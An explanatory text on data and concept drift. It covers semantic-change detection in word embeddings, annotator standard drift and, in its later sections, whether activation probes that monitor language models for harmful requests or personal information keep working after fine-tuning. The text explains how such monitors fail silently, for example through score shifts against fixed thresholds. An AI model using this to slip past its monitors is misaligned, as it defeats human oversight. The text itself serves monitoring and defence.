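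The tests of ICD3 used 14 datasets, seven of them real, with planted drift and a largest cluster 15 times the size of the smallest. Half of the batches contained drift, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. ICD3 averaged 73%, compared with 55% for the best of six other methods. The better of its two versions reached over 99% on spacecraft data but only about 52% on forest-cover data. The tests measured detection and included pictures of the drifting regions, but did not involve operators. The method can also miss a cluster that shrinks or disappears, because neither change produces examples outside the cluster's old boundary.

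### Dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes

An operator may care more about what made a model worse than about everything that changed in the data. Causal attribution divides the loss of accuracy among the mechanisms that produce the data. It starts from a causal graph, which shows how variables influence each other. Each variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes, and one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

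Suppose the share of messages with links rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of those messages that are spam falls from 80% to 60%. The filter's accuracy drops from 85% to 63%, a loss of 22 percentage points. Assume that a link influences whether the user regards a message as spam. The two mechanisms are then how often links occur and how users label messages with and without them. Accuracy would be 81% if only the frequency of links had changed and 75% if only the labeling had. These losses of 4 and 10 points don't add up to 22 because each change makes the other more harmful.

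The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, solves this by averaging each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes. The rise in links lowers the score by 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its share is 8. The change in labelling lowers it by 10 or 18 points, so its share is 14. In 2023, Haoran Zhang and colleagues proposed this method for explaining changes in model performance and tested it on artificial, partly artificial and real data.

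These shares don't show how much accuracy retraining would recover. Real drift accounts for 14 of the lost points here, but most messages with links are still spam, so the filter's old rule remains the best one for this feature.

The shares also depend on the causal graph. We could just as reasonably assume that a message's purpose influences whether its sender includes a link. The mechanisms are then the overall proportion of spam, which rises from 45% to 55%, and how often spam and legitimate mail each contain links. Under this graph, the same messages give a different result: the rise in spam adds about 4 points to the filter's accuracy, and the change in the use of links lowers it by about 26 points. The counts fit both graphs equally well, so the operator has to choose between them using knowledge of how the mail is produced.

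## How is change in the meaning of words detected?

Lexical semantic change is a change in what a word means between two periods. A stream learner receives examples with recorded features and, eventually, labels, but researchers studying semantic change have only text, which doesn't record what people meant by a word. They infer its meaning from the words around it, using an idea that linguists developed in the 1950s. For example, "broadcast" appeared near words about sowing seed in the early 20th century, and later near words about radio.

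*Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two broad kinds of change in meaning: linguistic drift, a slow change in a word's core meaning, and cultural shift, a change in its associations, as when "Syria" became associated with war. Both change which words usually appear near it, so a method based only on context can confuse them.

### One vector space for each period

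An embedding represents a word by a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, so that words with similar contexts have similar vectors. A common way to learn embeddings is skip-gram with negative sampling. It gives each word one vector, v_w, for when it is the word of interest, and another, v_c, for when it is part of the context. Training adjusts the vectors so that 1/(1 + exp(−v_c · v_w)) is high for pairs of words that occur near each other in the text and low for random pairs.

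Diachronic embeddings use a separate vector space for each period. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained one space per decade on texts in English, French, German and Chinese. The longest series covered 200 years.

The vectors from two such spaces can't be compared directly. Training starts from random numbers and depends only on how the vectors relate to each other, and rotating the whole space doesn't change those relations. Kutuzov and colleagues explain that even two runs on the same text produce different vectors, although the similarities between words are roughly the same. A word's vectors from 1900 and 1990 may therefore point in different directions even if its meaning never changed.

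### Rotating one space onto the other

Hamilton and colleagues solve this with orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let A and B be matrices that hold the old and new vectors of all shared words, one word per column. The method looks for the rotation Q that minimizes

‖QA − B‖²,

the sum of squared distances between each word's rotated old vector and its new one. (Q may also be a reflection. Both leave the angles between words unchanged.) The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ, which writes this matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The best rotation is Q = UVᵀ.

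After the alignment, the change in a word's meaning is the cosine distance between its rotated old vector x and its new vector y, which is 1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖‖y‖). The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a language has five words, each with a vector of length 1 in two dimensions, so that an angle describes each word completely. The new space is arbitrarily rotated by 90° from the old one. "Broadcast" has also moved 60° from "seed" towards "radio".

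| Word | Old angle | New angle | Distance before alignment | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | 0° | 90° | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| radio | 90° | 180° | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| ship | 180° | 270° | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| bread | 270° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| broadcast | 15° | 165° | 1.87 | 0.35 |

Before alignment, every word seems to have changed completely. The four stable words have turned by 90° and "broadcast" by 150°. The best single rotation is a compromise of about 101°, which leaves the stable words 11° out of place and "broadcast" 49°. The distance for "broadcast" is therefore lower than the 0.50 that its 60° movement relative to the stable words should give, because the alignment has cancelled part of that movement. With thousands of stable words, one changed word would hardly affect the rotation.

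### The assumption that most words are stable

Now suppose that "seed", "radio", "ship" and "bread" all move by 60° while "broadcast" stays where it is. The best rotation fits the majority, so the four words that moved get a distance of 0.02 and "broadcast" gets 0.35. If all five move together, every distance is zero, because Procrustes alignment measures each word's movement relative to the others and removes any movement they all share. The method therefore assumes that most words are stable, though it doesn't matter which. That assumption is harder to justify when the two spaces come from two versions of a changing model.

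Less orderly changes can also distort the alignment. *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons* (2019) describes a version of Procrustes that learns to exclude words that fit the common rotation badly. On English historical embeddings, it excluded 45.5% of the words. A word can also fit badly because its vector is noisy, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many words changed meaning. Ordinary Procrustes matched "car", "driver" and "eve", whose meanings hadn't changed, with "cab", "stepped" and "anniversary".

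The basic method still finds many real changes. Hamilton and colleagues tested it on 28 documented shifts, such as "awful" moving towards "disgusting" and away from "majestic". With skip-gram vectors from Google Books, it got the direction right every time, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. On a cleaner but much smaller corpus, these figures fell to 87.5% and 50%. Of the ten words in English fiction that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, they judged that seven had really changed meaning. One of the others, "romance", had moved because some scanned books carried advertisements on their covers.

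### Avoiding the alignment

One alternative is to compare a word's similarities to other words. In the example, the angle between "broadcast" and "seed" grows from 15° to 75° no matter how the spaces are rotated. Another alternative is to start each period's training from the previous period's vectors, which keeps the spaces roughly aligned.

Temporal referencing trains a single vector space on text from all periods together. To study "computer", it replaces each occurrence from the 1920s with the token "computer_1920", each from the 1930s with "computer_1930", and so on. When "computer" appears as context for another word, it keeps its ordinary form. All versions of the target word then have vectors in the same space, and the vectors for context words are trained on more data. The method still assumes that the context words keep fairly stable meanings.

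In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) tested this with artificial changes. They divided modern text at random into seven "periods" and gradually put each of 356 words into the contexts of a different word. For example, "shoulders" replaced "horde" in some sentences. Another 356 words became more frequent by the same amount but kept their own contexts. The task was to distinguish the two groups by when each word's vector moved most. Temporal referencing had an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for Procrustes.

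Calling every word changed would give a score of 0.67. Procrustes identified only 37% of the stable words, compared with a third for guessing and 57% for temporal referencing. The test was rudimentary and used only the position of the largest movement, but it shows how easily alignment noise can look like a change of meaning.

### A vector for every use

All these methods give a word one vector per period, which blends its senses. A contextual model, such as BERT, produces a vector for each use of a word, based on the sentence around it. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (Kurtyigit, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to compare the uses from two periods. The first, average pairwise distance, is the mean distance between the vectors of old and new uses. The second is the cosine distance between the average vectors of the two periods.

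These measures can disagree. Suppose a word has two senses with perpendicular vectors, and all uses of one sense have the same vector. If each sense accounts for half of the uses in both periods, nothing has changed, but the average pairwise distance is 0.5 because half of all pairs combine different senses. The average pairwise distance is also 0.5 if the word has only one sense in the first period and uses both equally often in the second. The distance between averages is 0 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, so in this example only the distance between averages separates stable ambiguity from change.

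A third option is to cluster a word's uses, treat each cluster as a sense and compare how common each sense is in the two periods. The result is easier to interpret, but its accuracy depends on whether the clusters match real senses.

### SemEval-2020 Task 1

Until 2020, researchers mostly tested their methods on different words, often hand-picked. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) was the first shared competition with human judgements in four languages. The table shows the corpora and the best scores in each language among the teams that described their systems. The scores in a row may come from different teams.

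| Language | Older texts | Newer texts | Test words | Accuracy of always answering "unchanged" | Best accuracy | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860 | 1960–2010 | 37 | 56.8% | 73.0% | 0.44 |
| German | 1800–1899 | 1946–1990 | 48 | 64.6% | 75.0% | 0.73 |
| Latin | 2nd–1st century BC | 1st–20th century AD | 40 | 35.0% | 70.0% | 0.46 |
| Swedish | 1790–1830 | 1895–1903 | 31 | 74.2% | 77.4% | 0.60 |

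For the modern languages, the organizers sampled up to 100 uses of each word from each period. Annotators rated how related the meanings were in pairs of uses, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses, so that pairs rated 3 or 4 tended to fall in the same group and pairs rated 1 or 2 in different ones. This took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours. Latin has no native speakers, so one annotator per word compared its uses with dictionary definitions.

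Systems had to complete two subtasks without any training labels. The first was to identify which words had gained or lost a sense. In the modern languages, a sense counted as gained if it had at most two uses in the older sample and at least five in the newer one. The second was to rank the words by how much the relative frequencies of their senses had changed. The organizers measured this change with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 when the two samples have no senses in common.

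The subtasks measure different things. The Swedish word *ledning* gained a fairly rare sense, with no uses in the older sample and 14 in the newer one. It counts as changed in the first subtask but has a distance of only 0.34. The German *Eintagsfliege*, which means a mayfly or anything short-lived, kept both main senses, but one rose from 12 uses to 85 while the other fell from 45 to 6. The word counts as unchanged in the first subtask, although its distance is 0.66.

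The competition attracted 33 teams. Averaged over the four languages, the best accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 57.6% for always answering "unchanged", and the best rank correlation was 0.527. The top systems in both subtasks used static embeddings, which give each word one vector per period. The best contextual systems reached an accuracy of 63.7% and a correlation of 0.374. This surprised the organizers, because only contextual models can distinguish a word's senses. In English, however, a contextual system scored best in both subtasks.

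Schlechtweg and colleagues suggest that researchers hadn't worked out how to use contextual models for this task, and that models pretrained on other text bring in irrelevant information. The competition also supplied shuffled sentences with every word reduced to its dictionary form, which suits static methods better. Kurtyigit and colleagues later gave BERT the original German sentences and changed only the test word to its dictionary form. The distance between averages reached a rank correlation of 0.738, slightly above the 0.710 of their best static model. Both scores are optimistic because they tuned the models on the same test words.

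Small test sets make such comparisons uncertain. With 37 English words, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. *OP-IMS @ DIACR-Ita* (Kaiser, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2020) reports 94% accuracy in an Italian competition using skip-gram vectors and Procrustes, but the test had only 18 words. The method labelled a word as changed if its distance was more than one standard deviation above the average for the whole vocabulary. Its only error was on *piovra*, a word for a sea creature that also came to mean a criminal organization, so the official label of "unchanged" may have been wrong.

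### Training on judgements about meaning

BERT learns to predict missing words, so its vectors also reflect grammar and other features that don't matter for meaning. Word-in-context data train a model more directly on meaning, because each example has two sentences containing the same word and a label for whether the word means the same in both. In 2023, Pierluigi Cassotti and colleagues introduced XL-LEXEME, a multilingual model trained on such pairs to give similar vectors to uses with the same meaning. It outperformed earlier methods on the SemEval data in English, German and Swedish, but not in Latin. Its training task closely resembles what the SemEval annotators did, which probably explains much of its success.

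A large language model can make these judgements without special training. A researcher can show it two uses of a word and ask how closely they are related, or ask it for a substitute for the word. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reports that Periti and colleagues tested several such prompts with ChatGPT in 2025. They found the approach promising, but BERT-like models still did better, especially at fine distinctions over short periods. Newer language models may have changed this. Researchers also use language models alongside an encoder that measures the change. According to *HALTT* (2026), recent work uses language models to find word senses and write definitions of them. Historians can check a definition much more easily than a distance between vectors.

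Simpler features can also compete with embeddings. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the grammatical relations in which a word appears, such as which verbs take it as their object. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) tracks semantic frames, the types of situation that words evoke. Both papers report better results than several embedding models, and both methods let a researcher see which uses account for the change.

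A better score on SemEval doesn't always mean better detection, because the benchmark contains errors. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, checked the first 100 lines of each corpus and counted 212 misread words in the older Swedish text and 90 in the newer one. In German, they found 2 in the older text and 68 in the newer one, so a method could mistake worse scanning for a change in language. The preprocessing of the English text tagged "landing" in "without landing" as the noun "land", one of the test words. They also found strong evidence that the German *Seminar* had shifted from a university department to a course, although the benchmark labels it unchanged.

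### When nothing has changed

A method that measures change always returns a number, even when meanings have stayed the same. Hamilton and colleagues used the distances they measured to propose two laws. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly. Under the law of innovation, words with many senses change faster than others of the same frequency.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, checked whether the same patterns appear in text where no change in meaning is possible. They shuffled English fiction from 1900 to 1999 so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one. In a regression that also allowed for differences between words, frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real corpus and 56% in the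 shuffled one. Adding the number of senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%. Some real effect may remain, but it is much weaker than the original analysis suggested.

Rare words seem to change more than common ones, mostly because of sampling noise. Suppose "sea" appears near 10% of a word's uses in both periods. With 100 uses in each period, chance typically makes the two observed shares differ by about four percentage points. With 10,000 uses in each, the difference is about 0.4 points.

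To avoid the noisier vectors that some models give rare words, Hamilton and colleagues chose skip-gram and started each decade's training from the previous decade's results. The shuffling test used a different kind of embedding, but Dubossarsky and colleagues also drew 30 random samples from the text of a single year, 1999, and skip-gram gave similar results in that test. Frequency also affected many SemEval systems, even though the organizers had balanced the test words for it. For a range of models, the correlation between predicted change and frequency exceeded 0.8.

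Shuffling can also provide a baseline for individual words. If "harm" has a distance of 0.3 between two periods, a researcher can compare that with the distances found after shuffling texts between the periods, as the MMD test shuffles old and new inputs. This accounts for the word's frequency, which is the same in every shuffled copy, but not for a change of topic. If newspapers begin to write about harm mainly in connection with the internet, the real periods will differ more than the shuffled ones, even if the word's meaning has not changed.

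*How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) compared general tweets from before the pandemic with tweets about COVID-19. Words that were frequent in the COVID-19 tweets had changed more in measured meaning, the reverse of the law of conformity, and the paper presents this as a new law of semantic change. But the COVID-19 tweets were all on one topic, and their most frequent words are likely to be those most closely tied to it. Those words would have appeared in different contexts even if both collections had come from the same day.

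Differences between groups of writers can have the same effect. If one political group supplies more of the newer texts, a word may seem to change meaning even though neither group has changed how it uses the word. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes a study that compared political viewpoints rather than periods and found that the law of conformity still held. The study also found that abstract words were more likely to differ in sense between viewpoints, which matters for moral vocabulary because most of it is abstract.

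### Concept creep in words for harm

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice, had expanded over recent decades. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" comes to include the behaviour of adults at work. Vertical creep extends it to milder cases.

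Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, looked for horizontal creep in journal abstracts from 1980 to 2019. They used diachronic embeddings and an older method that measures how widely a word's contexts are spread. The spread within a period can be the average distance between pairs of the word's uses. For a word with two senses whose vectors are perpendicular, it is 0 if all uses have the same sense, 0.32 if the senses are split 80 to 20, and 0.5 if they are equally common. Several words had broadened. "Addiction" had extended from physical dependence on substances to psychological dependence on gaming and the internet, and "trauma" had moved towards psychological meanings.

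To detect vertical creep, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Inflation of "Trauma" in Psychology*, measured the emotional severity of the words near "trauma". In more than 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2017, these words became less severe. Xiao and colleagues (2023) used the same approach for "anxiety" and "depression" and expected the nearby words to become milder too. They became more severe, both in 133 million words of psychology abstracts and in a general American corpus of over 500 million words. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people increasingly discuss both as clinical conditions. Concept creep therefore isn't a general rule for psychological vocabulary, and more severe contexts don't necessarily show that people now reserve a word for worse cases.

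These studies observe only the occasions when someone used the word. Suppose writers discuss 100 severe and 100 mild incidents a year, and call 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones "abuse". Mild incidents make up 10 of the 100 uses, or 10%. If writers lower their standard and call 90% of the mild incidents abuse, the share rises to 90 out of 180, or 50%. But the share also rises to 50% if their standard stays the same and they discuss 900 mild incidents a year instead of 100.

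If the incident is the input and the writer's choice of word is the label, the first change is real drift and the second is virtual drift. The uses of "abuse" look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher also needs the incidents that writers described without the word. Writers would describe 10 mild incidents this way after the real drift and 810 after the virtual drift.

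## What is different when the learner drifts and not the world?

Work on stream learning usually makes three assumptions. The first is that the features are fixed, so retraining a spam filter doesn't change whether a message contains a link. The second is that the labels come from outside the learner, from users or later events, and are correct. The third is that when the filter and the labels disagree, the filter should change.

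These assumptions are less reliable for a language model that has to recognize private information. The model's features are not a fixed list, because it converts text into activations, which are long lists of numbers inside the network, and further training changes how it does so. Its labels come from other models or from annotators, whose judgement can shift. Adapting to the latest labels may also be the wrong response, for example if the annotators have become careless about home addresses.

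### World, learner and standard

Suppose a company uses a language model to flag messages that contain private information, which its guidelines define as facts about a person that the public can't look up.

World drift is a change in the data source. If the phone company stops publishing its directory, home phone numbers become private, even though the guidelines are the same. Learner drift is a change in the model itself. A model that is fine-tuned, or trained further, on customer-service conversations might stop flagging home addresses. Standard drift is a change in the judgements of the people who supply the labels. They might begin to mark the name of a person's employer as private, even though anyone can still look it up.

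Concept drift is usually defined as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The closed directory and the stricter annotators both change P(Y | X), so both count as real drift, and the definition doesn't distinguish them. The fine-tuned model isn't part of that distribution, so by this definition no concept has drifted when the model stops flagging addresses.

### Finding out which one moved

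If the model used to agree with the annotators on 90% of messages and now agrees on 78%, any of the three could have caused the drop. To find out which, the company can change one at a time and hold the other two fixed.

| Messages | Standard for the labels | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 90% |
| Old | Old | New | 89% |
| Old | New | Old | 81% |
| New | Old | Old | 88% |
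| New | New | New | 78% |

In this example, most of the loss comes from the annotators' new standard. The three separate losses happen to add up to the total, but they don't have to, because one change can make another more harmful.

To test the new model on old messages with old labels, the company needs an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with agreed labels on which it tests every version of the model. It should compare the two models' answers case by case, because a change may not show up in overall accuracy. If the old model was wrong on 10% of the anchor set and the new one is wrong on a different 10%, both are 90% accurate, but they give different answers on 20% of the cases.

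World drift is the hardest to isolate because someone has to judge new messages by the old standard. The original annotators may have left or changed their minds, and written guidelines never settle every case. World drift can also make an anchor set outdated. After the directory closes, a new model is right to flag a home phone number, even though this contradicts the old label. The test correctly shows that the model has changed, but a person still has to decide whether it should have.

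Tests for drift in standards also need a baseline for ordinary inconsistency. In an exploratory check in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one annotator rated some items twice without knowing they were repeats. The two ratings were identical 54.2% of the time and within one point 86.1% of the time. If that annotator rated the same items a year later and matched 54% of the earlier ratings, that match rate would not be evidence of drift.

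### How a rare category grows

Annotators' standards can shift just because the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

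Levari and colleagues then tried to get rid of the effect. It remained when they told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was abrupt. Asking participants to judge the same colour the same way throughout did not reduce it. Also offering $10 to the five most consistent participants made the effect smaller but did not remove it. When blue dots instead became more common, participants' concept of blue shrank.

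More complex judgements changed in the same way. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. In the last of the seven studies, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

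In stream terms, the experimenters produced virtual drift, and the participants turned it into real drift by changing how they labelled the same inputs. This could easily hide an improvement. Suppose that, of 1,000 messages, 200 are clearly private and 200 are borderline. Annotators mark all of the clear cases and 20% of the borderline ones, 240 in total. Later, only 20 messages are clearly private, but annotators mark 60% of the 200 borderline ones, so the total is 140. The count falls by 42%, but it would have fallen by 75% under the old standard. A model trained on the new labels will also learn the annotators' wider concept of "private".

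The effect depends on whether people find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants' concept of blue widened without feedback, as before, but narrowed when they learned after every dot whether their answer was correct. A likely reason is that mistakes about a rare category are mostly false alarms, and people who see their mistakes try to make fewer of them. Giving annotators feedback on agreed cases may therefore replace one bias with the opposite one. The widening was also weak and not statistically significant in *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images.

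Models that supply labels may drift differently from people. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small recurrent neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. When tested on data where that category was the minority, the network recognized only 61% of the minority examples but nearly all of the majority ones, the opposite of what Levari's participants did. The network had learned from correct labels, so it is more comparable to people who receive feedback. It is also too simple to show how a large language model would behave as an annotator. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models which evaluate one another's work can reach consistent verdicts while moving away from human judgement. If so, agreement among several model annotators would be poor evidence that their standard has stayed the same.

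### Revising the criteria while grading

People also change their standards because they discover what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They asked nine professionals who work with language models to use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model had to extract entity names from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, graded some outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks matched their grades.

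Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then required it of only most entities after seeing what the model typically produced. Another participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said it was hard to know until you saw it. Some went back and changed earlier grades, while one marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades.

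Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle all the criteria before looking at outputs. That is a strong claim from a study of nine people doing one task for about an hour, though anyone who has marked exams will find it plausible. If criteria change as people look at outputs, old labels are harder to use as a fixed reference. The participant who worked out a rule for hashtags had a better standard afterward, so a later model that follows the new rule should not count as having drifted for the worse. By contrast, a student who rejects a harmless proposal because bad ones have become rare has not learned anything about ethics. Both changes appear in an anchor set as new judgements on old cases, so telling an improvement from a mistake requires examining the reasons for those judgements.

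Some changes are harder to classify. Relaxing a standard from "all proper nouns" to "most" may reflect what the user needs, or the user may have got used to a mediocre model. In the second case, the model's outputs have shaped the standard used to judge them, so they will meet it more often even though the model is no better.

### When the features themselves move

Learner drift has a long history in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks with little or no access to data from earlier ones. Suppose a network learns to recognize cats and dogs. It converts each photograph into features, stores the average features of each animal, and classifies a new photograph by the nearest average. Training on birds then changes the features it computes for every photograph, including those of cats and dogs, but the stored averages are still based on the old features. Researchers call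 this feature drift.

With a single feature, the cats might average 2 and the dogs 6, so the boundary between them is at 4. If training on birds raises the feature by 3 for every photograph, cats now average 5, and the network classifies most of them as dogs. The feature still separates the two animals as well as before, because their averages are still 4 apart, so recalculating those averages from a few old photographs would correct the boundary. If training had instead moved both cats and dogs to 5, the feature would no longer separate them, and recalculating the averages wouldn't help.

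The same thing can happen when developers fine-tune a language model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites work by Galichin and colleagues, who also use the term "feature drift". They found that features of a base model, the version before chat training, remain relevant in the chat model but activate in different patterns.

Ordinary drift tests are of little use on a changing model's activations. If an operator runs the same prompts through two versions of a model and compares the activations with a test such as MMD, almost any substantial update will set off an alarm. The operator needs to know whether the model still represents a particular distinction, such as private versus not private, and whether existing tools can still detect it.

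### Can a fixed probe read a changed model?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. Operators can use one to monitor a language model, such as by flagging prompts that contain personal information. But a probe learns from the activations of one version of the model, and developers keep changing models afterward.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them on updated versions of the same models. The probes covered four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether the model should refuse. Duan tested five versions of each probe at six layers of the network, across 12 kinds of update, some of which were available for only one model. This gave 2,520 test cells. Because the test prompts and labels stayed the same,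 any loss in performance came from the change in the model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Test cells | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | 840 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with added weights (LoRA) | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, with the added weights merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

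Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It is meant to leave the model's outputs unchanged, and it did almost no damage to the probes. Fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model, often damaged the probes.

The damage to probes depended as much on the concept as on the update. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57.1% of all cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, close to the wording of the text, and that fine-tuning displaces such properties more easily than broad ones. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models directly on removing personal information, so part of the damage may be specific to those two conditions.

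The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. Cells that differ only in layer or probe version share the same model, update and prompts, so there are only 84 distinct combinations. The fine-tuning results come from 14 updated models, but six are merged copies that performed almost exactly like the originals, so there are effectively about eight. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance, but the percentages could be quite different for other models.

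In most cases the models hadn't lost the distinction. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This resembles the Procrustes alignment of word vectors. Of the 216 cells tested, 111 needed repair, and realignment worked in all 111.

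"Worked" meant regaining half of the lost AUC or getting above 0.70, which is a low bar for a safety monitor. The results were much better than that, with the probes for personal information returning to an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps learned from mismatched prompts failed, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models. The repair also requires access to the old model or a record of its activations. A repaired probe shows only that the updated model still represents the old distinction. Only a test of the model's behaviour can show whether it still acts on that distinction.

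### Rotation and thresholds

Tsatsos's October 2026 study seems to contradict Duan's. It covered four base models and two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The probes detected harmful requests and were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a computer process or a person.

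Tsatsos measured how far each model had changed using the direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts. Distillation had rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts.

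The two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's refusal probe, which also used XSTest, was by far the most stable of the four. Duan found the most damage in the probe for personal information, and Tsatsos didn't test one. The amount of training can't explain the difference, since distillation on 800,000 examples involves much more training than Duan's fine-tuning.

A simplified calculation shows why a large rotation can lower a probe's AUC only slightly. Suppose the probe's scores for private and other messages form two bell curves with the same spread and averages 3 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(3/√2), or 0.98, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. If an update rotates the direction between the two groups by 35 degrees, the old probe still captures cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation. That leaves 2.46 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.96.

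A shift in the average is more dangerous. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks messages, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. But a monitor flags messages above a fixed threshold, so the same rise can change which messages it flags. In the table, the threshold is halfway between the two original averages, and the rotation is around that point.

| | Separation | AUC | Private messages flagged | Other messages flagged |
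|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.00 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| After a 35° rotation | 2.46 | 0.96 | 89% | 11% |
| Rotation, and all scores 1.5 higher | 2.46 | 0.96 | 99.7% | 61% |
| Rotation, and all scores 1.5 lower | 2.46 | 0.96 | 39% | 0.3% |

In the last two rows, the probe ranks messages exactly as well as after the rotation alone, but the monitor either flags most of the harmless messages or misses most of the private ones. An operator who checked only the AUC would not notice either problem.

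The same formula suggests that rotation hurts weaker probes more. A 35-degree rotation lowers this strong probe's AUC by about 0.02. A probe that starts at 0.85, like Duan's typical one for personal information, would lose almost 0.05, which is close to the threshold for a large drop. Real activations don't form perfect bell curves, though, and the probes in Tsatsos's distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation. This was more than the angles predicted, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

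Thresholds did fail in that study, most clearly when carried from one set of prompts to another. On the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The evidence that thresholds fail when carried from one model to another is less direct. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, though the AUC hardly changed. An upward shift in the scores would explain this. An operator can correct such a shift by running messages known to be harmless through the new model and raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is acceptable.

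A probe may also keep working after an update because it detects something other than the concept. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the prompt text had an AUC of 0.64, and one of the four probes reached just 0.67 on its base model. Alarming words are the same for every model, so a probe that mostly responds to them could stay accurate even if the model's representation of harm had changed.

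## How has drift in the dispositions of language models been measured?

Most studies of change in language models measure dispositions, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines as stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. These studies look at what models do, whereas probes test whether a model's activations still separate one kind of case from another.

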